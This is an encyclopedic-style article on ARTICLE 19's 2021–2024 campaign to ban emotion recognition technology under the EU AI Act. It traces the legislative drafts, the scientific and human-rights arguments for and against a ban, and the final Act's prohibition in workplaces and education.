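# ARTICLE 19's campaign to ban emotion recognition in the EU AI Act

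## The technology, the organisation and the campaign from 2021 to 2024

Developers of emotion recognition technology claim it can infer a person's emotional state from signals such as facial movement, voice, posture or heart rate. In January 2021 ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation in London, called for a complete ban on its design, sale and use. The European Union was then preparing the AI Act, its first general law on artificial intelligence, and for three years ARTICLE 19 and a shifting coalition of other groups tried to get a ban into the law. The Act that the European Parliament passed in March 2024 contains a partial ban. It prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and mostly allows it elsewhere under conditions.

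### What the technology claims to do

*Emotional Entanglement* (2021), the report that opened ARTICLE 19's campaign, describes emotion recognition as a biometric application, meaning that it uses data about a person's body or behaviour. Developers train software on large amounts of data to try to sort people into categories such as anger, surprise, fear or happiness. The software can analyse faces, body movements, tone of voice, spoken or typed words, and physiological signals such as blood pressure and breathing rate. In China, where ARTICLE 19 studied the market, police used the technology to pick out "suspicious" individuals and schools used it to monitor pupils' attention.

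People often confuse emotion recognition with facial recognition, which may use the same camera. Facial recognition software compares a face with stored faces, either to find one person among many or to confirm that a person is who they say they are. The result can be checked against facts about the person's identity. Emotion recognition is used to judge how someone feels, and no identity document can confirm that. ARTICLE 19 notes that many people believe such a claim can't be proved or disproved at all.

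A second boundary separates emotion recognition from devices that only measure the body. Vidushi Marda, writing for ARTICLE 19, and Ella Jakubowska, writing for the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), give the example of a heart monitor that predicts the likelihood of a heart attack. The monitor infers a physiological state, while an emotion recognition system may use the same pulse to infer that the person is afraid or lying. The campaigners wanted to outlaw this second kind of inference, and a ban that ignored the difference would have covered much ordinary medical equipment.

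### Why a free-expression group took up the subject

ARTICLE 19 takes its name from the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects freedom of opinion and expression. It says it defends the freedom to speak and the freedom to know, by which it means the right to demand information from people in power. Emotion recognition software is not an obvious subject for such a group.

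ARTICLE 19 connects emotion recognition to free expression mainly through surveillance. It holds that mass biometric monitoring has a chilling effect because people say less when they know someone is watching them. Emotion recognition arguably makes this worse, since what it observes (a tone of voice, a typed sentence, a look of boredom) is itself a form of expression. In the 2021 report, the organisation also linked the technology to privacy, protest, non-discrimination and the right of suspects not to incriminate themselves. Later that year, ARTICLE 19 (2021) published a policy brief on biometrics with two case studies, one on facial recognition and the other on how emotion recognition limits free expression.

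ARTICLE 19 also picked emotion recognition because few people were paying attention to it yet. It thought that campaigners had reacted too late to earlier biometric technologies, when these were already widespread. Asher-Schapiro (2021), in *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns*, covered the report's launch on 27 January for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Two weeks later, Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity* (2021) relayed the call for a ban to civil servants. The report was about China, and ARTICLE 19 addressed its recommendations to the Chinese government, the international community, the companies it had investigated, and civil society and academia. The EU's AI Act was proposed three months later, which gave ARTICLE 19 a specific law in which to seek a ban.

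### The AI Act's tiers and procedure

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the original proposal had four tiers. Article 5 prohibited a short list of practices. The second tier, high-risk systems, was allowed subject to requirements on matters such as documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The third, under Article 52, carried only transparency duties, and the fourth, which covered everything else, was left largely unregulated. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the two then meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over the final text, which Parliament and the Council must both formally adopt. A group that wants a ban therefore has to get it into Article 5 and keep it there through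 the trilogue.

### Demands and drafts, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 did not include emotion recognition among the prohibitions in Article 5. For most uses, the only duty was to tell people that a system was in operation. *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, a comparison in the legal journal *eucrim*, describes this as treating emotion detection as a "medium-low risk application". The Commission was stricter about the state than about private companies, and put polygraphs and similar tools for detecting emotional states in the high-risk tier when police or border authorities used them.

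ARTICLE 19 welcomed the idea that some practices should never be legal but was disappointed by the list of banned practices. It called the transparency duties weak and largely ineffective for protecting human rights. It was already campaigning against biometric mass surveillance as a member of EDRi's Reclaim Your Face campaign, and said it would continue.

On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued *Joint Opinion 5/2021* on the proposal. They called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, with exceptions for well-specified health and research purposes, subject to safeguards. They also recommended a ban on AI systems of unproven scientific validity, or in direct conflict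 with EU values, and gave the polygraph as an example. This was the closest any official EU body came to ARTICLE 19's position, but the two authorities could only advise. The paragraph on emotions cites no research or campaigners, so it is unclear whether they had read the January report.

The first big coalition text followed on 30 November 2021. Statewatch (2021) reproduced it in full in *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. Nine groups drafted it, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum. ARTICLE 19 was not one of them, but it was among the 123 organisations that eventually signed. The signatories wanted Article 5 to ban a long list of practices, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and the profiling of migrants. They asked for the ban on emotion recognition to cover systems that use physical, physiological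 or behavioural data "as well as biometric data", because the Commission's draft defined biometric data as data that can identify a person uniquely, and a system meant to read moods may well not identify anybody.

On 20 April 2022, two European Parliament committees, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties, released a draft report that was Parliament's first attempt at its own version of the Act. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the coalition gave it a mixed review: the rapporteurs, the members who steer a text through Parliament, had added a ban on predictive policing aimed at individuals and had improved the definition of emotion recognition by introducing a broader category of "biometrics-based data". They had not banned emotion recognition itself. European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial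 Intelligence Act draft* (2022) dates the coalition's response to 4 May and lists nine groups behind it, again not including ARTICLE 19.

That same month the coalition offered legislators ready-made amendments, one paper per subject. The paper on emotion recognition sought a comprehensive prohibition with a limited exemption for assistive technologies for people with disabilities, according to EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act: Civil society amendments*. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, records that it led the drafting with EDRi and the European Disability Forum. The exemption departed from the total ban, probably partly because of the Forum's role. ARTICLE 19 did help to write the paper on software that sorts people into groups by their bodily features, Access Now's *Amendments to the AI Acts treatment of biometric categorisation* (2022), which names it as one of five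 drafters.

### From Parliament's ban to the December deal

In *Emotion (Mis)Recognition*, which EDRi published on 2 February 2023, Marda and Jakubowska complained that the coalition was making progress in Parliament on public facial recognition while emotion recognition lagged behind. They argued that the draft law treated emotion recognition as mostly low risk and would legitimise it by giving it a place on the European market. They pointed to iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded experiment that tried to tell from travellers' faces whether they were lying about their immigration claims. ARTICLE 19's involvement is more visible in this article than in any other European text in the campaign.

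A second joint statement went to members of Parliament on 19 April 2023, according to Amnesty International's *EU: European Union must protect human rights in upcoming AI Act vote* (2023), which describes the coalition as led by EDRi. The statement, ARTICLE 19's *European Parliament: Make sure the AI act protects peoples' rights!*, again asked for a ban on the use of emotion recognition, with no exemption. This time ARTICLE 19 was one of the fourteen drafters.

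The following month, Parliament's two lead committees approved a text that banned emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The full chamber confirmed it on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's official summary of that vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the same four settings. The text went much further than the 2022 draft but still fell short of a total ban, because it did not cover uses such as a shop gauging its customers' moods or an advertiser testing reactions to a film.

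The Council had adopted its position in December 2022, according to a chronology by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. That position contained no ban on emotion recognition, so only Parliament supported the four-setting ban when the trilogue began.

Negotiators seem to have dropped policing and borders from the proposed ban on emotion recognition late in the talks. In a paper for the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the Council of the European Union (2023) deferred the high-risk uses related to biometrics and law enforcement, to be discussed with the Article 5 prohibitions "at a later stage". The prohibitions were apparently still unsettled on Friday 8 December, when Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that negotiators, who had been talking since Wednesday, had yet to find a balance on prohibited practices. They reached a deal that night.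 The European Parliament's press release on the agreement listed a ban on emotion recognition only "in the workplace and educational institutions".

A leaked document shows that the shorter list came from the Council. Maximilian Henning, in *The Member States' Wish List*, published the text that the Council proposed during the final trilogue. It limited the ban to workplaces and education and included the exception for medical or safety reasons, in almost the same words as the final law. Henning writes that Parliament wanted a near-complete ban, which slightly overstates its position, since its proposed ban covered four settings. He also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that Parliament's negotiators were divided over the Council's demands as a whole. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs, seemed to support them for a time, while Brando Benifei, the other, opposed them.

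The Council's text covered the remaining uses of emotion recognition with a general entry in the high-risk tier. It deleted the separate entries for police and border authorities, which the general entry made redundant. After two and a half years of negotiation, these authorities were still in the tier where the Commission had first put them. Employers and schools, however, went from a duty of disclosure to a prohibition, and most other users went from that duty to the high-risk requirements.

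ARTICLE 19 had joined a last protest against this outcome. Sixty organisations and 26 individual experts signed the open letter, ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights*. It is undated, but the signatories complain that the "supposedly final negotiation" is dragging on, which suggests the December session or shortly before it. They accused governments of trying to preserve emotion recognition, including AI "lie-detectors", for policing and migration, and of wanting to let companies export systems that the EU had banned. By this stage the coalition was defending Parliament's position more than pressing its own demands.

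Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The table shows the demands alongside the legal drafts.

| Date | Demand | Legal text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Ban on design, development, deployment, sale and transfer (ARTICLE 19 alone) | | ARTICLE 19 |
| April 2021 | | Commission: disclosure for most uses | ARTICLE 19 |
| June 2021 | Ban except for health and research (data protection authorities) | | EDPB and EDPS |
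| November 2021 | Ban on use (coalition; ARTICLE 19 signs) | | Statewatch |
| April 2022 | | Parliament's draft report: no ban | AlgorithmWatch |
| May 2022 | Comprehensive ban, assistive technology exempt (Access Now, EDRi and European Disability Forum lead) | | EDRi |
| February 2023 | Ban (ARTICLE 19 and EDRi staff) | | Marda and Jakubowska |
| April 2023 | Ban on use (EDRi leads the coalition; ARTICLE 19 co-drafts) | | ARTICLE 19 |
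| June 2023 | | Parliament: ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | European Parliament |
| Late 2023 | No concessions to the Council on police and migration uses (coalition; ARTICLE 19 signs) | | ARTICLE 19 |
| December 2023 | | Trilogue deal: ban in workplaces and education | European Parliament |
| March 2024 | | Parliament adopts the ban in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions | European Parliament |

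Neither the Commission, Parliament nor the Council ever adopted the total ban, and strictly speaking the coalition did not ask for it either. ARTICLE 19 made the widest demand in January 2021, covering the whole life of the product, from design to transfer abroad. In the joint statements of 2021 and 2023, the coalition asked for a ban on use, and the amendments of 2022 included an allowance for assistive technology. It would be unfair to read too much into the narrower wording, since a list of twenty demands has to be brief about each.

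### Evidence of influence

In April 2022 Parliament's rapporteurs proposed no ban on emotion recognition, but in spring 2023 its committees voted for a ban in four settings. The coalition lobbied for such a change throughout that period. In *Big wins, but gaps remain*, Access Now said that the committees' text incorporated protections that it and its partners had argued for, though a lobby group has reason to make that claim. An opponent's complaint is perhaps stronger evidence of the coalition's influence. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that defends the technology, named Access Now, EDRi and Bits of Freedom as critics and regretted that some policymakers had "embraced their concerns". The academic study *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, Access Now and others with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights in the Act.

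This evidence concerns the coalition, and the groups these observers single out are the ones that led the drafting. There is less evidence that ARTICLE 19's own research had an effect. Marda and Jakubowska had warned about the power of employers over employees, police over individuals and border authorities over migrants, and four months later Parliament banned the technology in all three relationships and in education. But those settings were also headings in the Commission's original list of high-risk areas, so members of Parliament did not need ARTICLE 19 to find them. The data protection authorities, whose advice carries more formal weight than any campaigner's, had also been recommending a broader ban since June 2021. ARTICLE 19 was early and supplied an argument that its partners shared, but it is hard to tell from the public record how much of the change in Parliament came from that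 argument.

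## The case for a total ban and the objections to it

ARTICLE 19 based its case for a ban on a survey of the Chinese market and a review of psychology and human rights law. The survey records what companies sell and how their customers use it. The argument against the technology itself comes from the review, so its strength does not depend on where the companies are based.

### What ARTICLE 19 found in China

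The researchers worked from documents. They searched two Mandarin-language academic databases for papers on emotion recognition and on micro-expressions, which are facial movements that last a fraction of a second. They also found 19 firms in the field in a Chinese company directory and kept the eight that served policing, driving or education. Articles mentioning those eight led them to 19 more companies, for a total of 27. ARTICLE 19 selected companies for which it could find credible material and named customers, and it acknowledges that some may have closed since.

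Ten of the companies sold to police and other security bodies. Their products scanned crowds, monitored people already under suspicion, or assisted in interrogations. The sellers assumed that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and can't keep it from showing on their faces. Interrogation software from one firm, Miaodong, was reportedly right half the time. After a police bureau shared archived interrogation videos with the company, it put the figure at 80%.

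A Great Wall Motors car played livelier music when it classed a test driver as angry, and the insurer Ping An demonstrated a system that predicted driving risk from drivers' faces. Eleven companies sold emotion recognition to schools. At Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, a system from the camera maker Hikvision graded pupils A, B or C on their expressions and behaviour. One pupil no longer dared to be absent-minded, and some found that the system rated them as concentrating if they stared straight ahead. The school announced in 2019 that it had stopped assessing expressions, though the cameras still detected pupils resting their heads on desks.

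None of the 27 companies seemed to have immediate plans to export. ARTICLE 19 thought exports could follow anyway, since Hikvision and Huawei already had large foreign markets for cameras and policing systems.

Research of this kind is good at showing what sellers promise and which institutions believe them. It can't show how well the products work, because the accuracy figures come from the companies, and it provides very little evidence of how common the products are. It applies to Europe only by analogy, and the finding on exports weakens that analogy further. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation disputes the analogy in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?*, arguing that the EU and the United States have strong protections for civil liberties that China lacks.

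### The European example

ARTICLE 19 found that Chinese academic and industry literature cited a European precedent, the EU-funded border experiment iBorderCtrl, as a success without mentioning the criticism it had attracted.

iBorderCtrl cost €4.5 million and worked in two stages, according to Fortune (2018). Travellers uploaded their documents at home and answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam studied their faces for signs of lying. At the border, officials rechecked those whom the system rated as risky. The system used 38 features, among them "left eye blink" and "increase in facial redness", as *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) records.

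Best Practice AI, quoting the news site Gizmodo, reports an accuracy of about 76% in an early test in which half the participants were told to lie. A member of the project team was confident of reaching 85%. Even 85% accuracy would be of little use for screening whole populations. Suppose one traveller in a thousand lies and the system judges liars and honest people correctly 85% of the time. Among 100,000 travellers, it would catch 85 of the 100 liars and flag 14,985 honest people, so more than 99% of those flagged would be innocent. The rate of one in a thousand is hypothetical, but any low rate of lying gives a similar result. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) use similar Bayesian reasoning in *The politics of deceptive borders* to conclude that the method was very unlikely to work in practice.

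A reporter for The Intercept (2019) took the test, and the system wrongly recommended her for further checks. She saw her result only after filing a request under European privacy law, because officials did not usually disclose results.

ARTICLE 19 wrote that iBorderCtrl's discriminatory potential "led to its retraction", but the European Commission's answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes a completed research project in which deception detection was one of several components. According to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, no lie or emotion detectors were in use at EU borders as of late 2024. iBorderCtrl is therefore good evidence that EU institutions would fund research into deception detection, but not that Europe had a market comparable to China's.

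### Whether the technology can do what its developers claim

ARTICLE 19 argues that emotion recognition cannot do what its developers claim, that it would violate human rights even if it could, and that no safeguard can fix this. It concludes that only a total ban is sufficient.

The claim about performance is aimed mainly at Basic Emotion Theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s. According to this theory, a few emotions, such as anger and fear, each have a characteristic facial expression that people of all cultures produce and recognise. Ekman also held that concealed emotions still show in micro-expressions. If these ideas were correct, software that measured facial muscle movements well enough could identify the emotions behind them.

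ARTICLE 19's main evidence against the theory is a review by five scientists of about 1,000 papers. The review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), covers anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, which has the same title, lists the four criteria the scientists applied. A scowl would reveal anger if people reliably scowled when angry, if they rarely scowled otherwise, if this pattern held across different studies and populations, and if the people scowling were demonstrably angry at the time.

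Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion, and the link between expressions and emotions is too weak, and varies too much between situations, individuals and cultures, for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

Campaigners sometimes made the review's findings sound stronger than they are. Marda and Jakubowska wrote that the reviewers "found no reliable relationship" between expressions and inner states, and that the technology "by definition" will never work. The claim about reliability is defensible if "reliable" has the reviewers' technical sense, though most readers will take it to mean that there is no relationship at all. The review measured the strength of the link and could in principle have found a stronger one, so it doesn't show that the technology "by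 definition" will never work.

Other researchers have found more consistency in facial expressions than the review might suggest. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to study which expressions appear in which situations, such as weddings or sporting competitions. According to Technology Networks, they analysed some 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries and found that the associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. One objection, made in an essay that Pocket republished, is that such a system detects movements and not their psychological meaning, because human raters supplied the labels that trained it. The study also links expressions to occasions, not to what people felt, and a wedding guest may smile out of politeness.

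A later experiment is harder to answer in this way because participants reported how they felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to short videos, mostly from participants in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what participants said they experienced, "despite massive individual differences". By contrast, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

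The two camps disagree less than the word "pseudoscience" implies. In an article published alongside the 2019 review, Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues argued that people express more than 20 emotions, using the voice and body as well as the face, and in ways that vary by culture and situation. Like the review, they rejected models that consider only six emotions and only the face. Yet some of the Chinese companies were selling roughly that kind of model. Hikvision's classroom system, for example, sorted faces into six emotions plus "neutral".

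Recent AI systems have become much better at one part of emotion recognition, rating the emotions that faces show. For one benchmark, four psychology experts rated each of 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, at first seemed no better than random guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to how the testers obtained the models' ratings, and reports that better measurement moves the models from below to above the level of agreement among the experts. Performance probably still depends on the task, since another 2026 paper is titled *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*

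An objection that machines are worse than people at judging expressions would therefore now be out of date. But the generated portraits show no real person's feelings, so the benchmark measures how well a model predicts what experts will see in a face. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which tests 20 models, also relies on labels, because it builds its questions from older collections of labelled faces. A model could agree with every human rater and still be wrong about what the person feels, because the raters may be wrong too.

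The evidence supports a narrower premise than the one ARTICLE 19 states. Nobody has shown that software can infer a person's emotion from their face reliably enough to justify a decision about that person. This is a strong reason to keep the software out of job interviews and police stations, but a weaker reason to prohibit research. The argument could also stop applying if the evidence changed.

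### Whether it would violate rights even if it worked

ARTICLE 19 therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy, and it finds one in international human rights law. Under that law, a state may interfere with privacy only if the interference is provided for by law, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. ARTICLE 19 holds that emotion recognition fails this test because it requires collecting intimate data from everyone in view, often without their knowledge. In all three Chinese sectors, people had little real choice about being there.

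ARTICLE 19 also argues that emotion recognition threatens free expression because people are judged as well as watched. People who know that a camera may class them as "suspicious" or "inattentive" will put on whatever expression they think will be rated well. Chinese academics feared that pupils would develop "performative personalities". Job seekers told researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information that they worried about having to show emotions that felt unnatural but might score well. ARTICLE 19 adds that freedom of expression includes the right not to express oneself. Software that treats every facial expression as a statement would take away that right, because people can hardly avoid showing facial expressions.

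Emotion recognition at protests would add guesses about people's moods to the surveillance they face while exercising their right to assemble. ARTICLE 19 cites the UN's special rapporteur on assembly, who would allow surveillance of protesters only when it targets people reasonably suspected of serious crime.

The most concrete argument for a ban concerns self-incrimination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects suspects from being compelled to testify against themselves or confess guilt, and ARTICLE 19 found Chinese writers who saw the technology as a way around such protections. A 2014 paper from a police university described it as a problem that suspects now responded to questions with silence, and proposed watching their micro-expressions while an officer mentioned names and objects connected with the crime. Police could reply that a twitch is physical evidence,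 like a fingerprint, but unlike a fingerprint, it would be used to infer what the suspect has chosen not to say.

To argue that emotion recognition discriminates, ARTICLE 19 relies on a study of basketball players' photographs. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran players' official portraits (400 of them, according to her article in The Conversation) through two commercial programs, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii and Face API from Microsoft. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's program scored them as three times as contemptuous. ARTICLE 19's report describes both results as anger. In one pair of smiling players with nearly equal smile scores, Face++ rated the white player 0.13% angry and the Black player 27%. The gap in Microsoft's scores disappeared as the smiles widened, but Face++ still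 rated Black players as angrier when the smiles were equal.

Rhue found discrimination in two products from 2018 that worked badly. An accurate system would presumably not have this fault, so the finding gives little support to the claim that emotion recognition would violate rights even if it worked. The arguments based on the rights to privacy, free expression and silence do support that claim, and they would become stronger as the software improved.

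The law may restrict the rights to privacy and expression in proportion to a legitimate aim, so arguments based on these rights justify a total ban only if no use could ever be proportionate. ARTICLE 19 calls surveillance "an inevitable outcome of all emotion recognition applications". That is plausible for a classroom camera but much less so for a program that an adult runs on a recording of their own voice.

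### Whether a tool that fails can still intrude

Castro thinks the critics contradict themselves when they call the technology an invasion of people's inner lives but also say it can't detect emotions. He argues that it can't violate privacy if it doesn't work.

The objection is partly right. Software that produces random labels does not reveal anyone's feelings, and campaigners who call it mind-reading concede too much to its sellers. But most of the harms ARTICLE 19 lists don't depend on an accurate reading. The camera still records people's faces, students still perform for it, and police may still act on the label. The ACLU of Massachusetts gives the example of a body camera that wrongly tells a police officer someone is hostile, which could contribute to an unnecessary shooting. Marda and Jakubowska point out that people have no way to disprove such labels.

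In posing this dilemma, Castro also assumes that the technology either works or doesn't, though his own view is that it "frequently works but has many limitations". Barrett and colleagues likewise found a link that was better than chance but too weak for diagnosis. Such a system can expose some people's feelings and misrepresent other people's, so the two complaints are compatible as long as neither is stated in absolute terms.

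### Why ARTICLE 19 rejects safeguards

In a follow-up to its first response to the AI Act proposal, ARTICLE 19 said it was unclear how the Commission's proposed duty to notify people would neutralise the risks. Access Now (2021) explained the problem more fully by comparing emotion recognition with the other technologies subject to the same duty. Labelling chatbots and deepfakes makes some sense because people might mistake a chatbot for a human or a deepfake for a real recording. The harm from emotion recognition does not come mainly from ignorance, since a job applicant who has read the notice still has to sit the interview.

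ARTICLE 19 also objected to how the proposal defined unacceptable risk. One prohibition applied only to systems that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause that individual physical or psychological harm. ARTICLE 19 argued that emotion recognition often harms groups, in ways no single member can prove. If police software treats expressions common in one community as suspicious, people from that community will be put on watchlists more often, but each of them may never find out, let alone prove that the software was the cause.

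Companies could meet the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems by following technical standards, and ARTICLE 19 distrusted the bodies that write them. It had worked in such bodies for seven years and reported that engineers and corporate interests dominate them and that few members know human rights law. It also said that a single standard can take two years or more, and that small groups lack the resources to take part for that long. Parliament would have no veto over the standards.

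These are good objections to the safeguards that the Commission proposed, but they don't show that every possible safeguard would fail. A law could forbid employers to use the technology, bar the resale of emotional data or require a court's permission, and ARTICLE 19 barely discusses such measures in its critique. ARTICLE 19 also called the proposal inconsistent for placing police uses in a higher tier than others, arguing that the impact on individuals is "equally grave". That claim is hard to accept for a shop display that changes its advertisement when a customer frowns.

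### Regulating by use

Castro notes that people read emotions all the time and that this is often useful. A teacher approaches a sad pupil differently from a frightened one, and a sales clerk adjusts to an angry customer. As services move online, he argues, software will need some of the same ability. It could also help people who are blind, or who have trouble identifying emotions, a group he puts at 10% of the population. Where police might abuse the technology, he would control the police through oversight and accountability. He also wants government laboratories to test products independently and companies to publish how well their products perform.

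Castro opposes both bans and "other restrictions", so he doesn't propose a list of forbidden uses. But if the benefits and dangers depend on who uses the software and on whom, the natural policy is to judge each use separately. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had already taken a similar approach in 2021, when it called for prohibitions in settings such as staff analysis, insurance, education and policing, according to Biometric Update.

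ARTICLE 19 answers that systems introduced for one purpose spread to others. Hangzhou No. 11 introduced facial recognition to take payments in its cafeteria, then used it for library loans and for reports to parents on what their children ate. Ping An was already moving towards using its safety system for insurance assessments. A total ban would also spare regulators from arguing over each new purpose once companies have customers to defend. This is a serious practical argument, but it also applies to many technologies that governments regulate without banning, and it has to be weighed against the loss of any useful applications.

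A ban has the fewest drawbacks in police interviews. The suspect can't leave, and an officer who trusts the software may treat a nervous face as a clue. Chinese security researchers often blamed false alarms on suspects faking their emotions, which turns the system's errors into further grounds for suspicion. Castro warns against "hamstring[ing]" law enforcement but cites no evidence that emotion recognition solves crimes. ARTICLE 19's premises all hold reasonably well in this setting, and independent testing of the software would not restore the suspect's right to silence.

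Driver fatigue alarms are less of a problem for a total ban than they seem. An alarm that responds to yawning and drooping eyelids infers a bodily state, so it falls outside emotion recognition as Marda and Jakubowska define it. However, Chinese manufacturers sold fatigue alarms and anger detection as one product. An AI Now Institute article on the findings of Shazeda Ahmed, who co-wrote ARTICLE 19's report, even describes analysing a motorist's face for distress as benign. A carefully drafted ban would allow the alarm and prohibit the anger detector. If the worry is that insurers will obtain the data, though, a rule against sharing it would address that more directly than a ban.

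Medical uses divide in a similar way. If software detects signs of epilepsy in a child's smile, doctors can check for the disease by other means, but software that reports a patient's sadness relies on the kind of inference that ARTICLE 19 disputes. The organisation feared that such tools would treat neurotypical behaviour as the norm, and it found no company that could explain how a classroom system would assess a pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It did not analyse in detail the use of these tools in medical institutions, where a patient may have agreed to the tool and a clinician can overrule it.

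A total ban is hardest to justify for devices that help autistic people. The company Affectiva began with a device like Google Glass that helped autistic wearers read other people's social and emotional cues. ARTICLE 19 mentions the device but sets this use aside too, and its recommendations contain no exemption for it, unlike the coalition's later amendments. Barrett and colleagues note that teaching autistic people to match stereotyped faces with emotions does not carry over well to everyday life, and a device built on the same stereotypes may mislead its wearer. The people it scans have also not agreed to be scanned. But the wearer chooses the device, can ignore it, and has no power to punish people for their expressions, so ARTICLE 19's arguments about employers, police and schools give little reason to ban it.

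## What the AI Act bans and how ARTICLE 19 judged it

The final AI Act regulates emotion recognition use by use, the approach ARTICLE 19 had argued against. The scope of the partial ban depends on a few phrases in the Act and on how the European Commission interprets them.

### The wording of the ban

Article 5(1)(f) forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to suppliers as well as to employers and schools. It does not cover design, development or export, which ARTICLE 19 also wanted to ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists the continued export of AI systems banned in the EU as a problem that still needs attention.

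The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) give the most detailed interpretation of the ban. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

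Recital 18, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives examples of emotions such as anger, shame and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the Act makes roughly the same distinction that Marda and Jakubowska made between a heart monitor and a fear detector. It also excludes the mere detection of an obvious expression. The Commission explains that a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but that software that infers from a smile that someone is happy is emotion recognition. Suppliers can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

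The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from such data. The Commission reads the ban in light of that definition, which narrows the ban by excluding software that analyses only the content of written text. However, the Act defines biometric data more widely than EU data protection law does, because the data need not identify anyone. This closes the gap that the coalition pointed out in November 2021.

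Article 3(39) also mentions intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) does not, so it is unclear whether the ban covers them. The Commission thinks it does. EPIC, an American privacy group, described the ban the same way in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) to the Dutch data protection authority. But *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. The wording of Article 5 fits the Forum's reading better. The difference could matter for software said to detect from an employee's voice that they are about to resign.

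The Commission interprets both "workplace" and "education" broadly. A workplace can be a shop, a stadium, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes public and private institutions at every level, online teaching, and admission tests.

By contrast, it reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Employers can't use the exception to look for burnout or depression among staff, or to monitor their general stress levels. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not property. A company may therefore check whether someone handling dangerous chemicals is too stressed to concentrate, but it may not use the data to judge their performance. Member states can pass stricter laws to protect workers,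 such as a ban on medical uses at work.

The Commission counts helping autistic employees and students as a medical reason, along with making workplaces and schools more accessible to blind or deaf people. This covers many of the uses that were hardest to justify banning. The medical label is a slightly awkward fit, since glasses that help someone understand a colleague's mood don't treat an illness, and a consumer product might not have the CE mark the Commission expects of therapeutic devices.

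### The rules for other uses

Emotion recognition outside work and education is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The systems that employers and schools may use under the medical and safety exception are also high-risk. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would include consumer smartwatches that use heart rate to detect feelings in this category.

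Article 50(3) also requires anyone who uses emotion recognition professionally to tell those exposed to it that the system is operating, whether it analyses them live or from a recording. *EU AI Act update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives the example of a game that captures a player's expressions. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice doesn't have to explain what the system is for, though data protection law may require that separately. Private use is exempt, so an autistic person who wears mood-reading glasses in daily life doesn't have to tell the people they meet.

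The duty also does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating criminal offences, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. Police may therefore be able to analyse a suspect's face without telling the suspect, even though ARTICLE 19's argument about self-incrimination is strongest in policing.

### Hard cases

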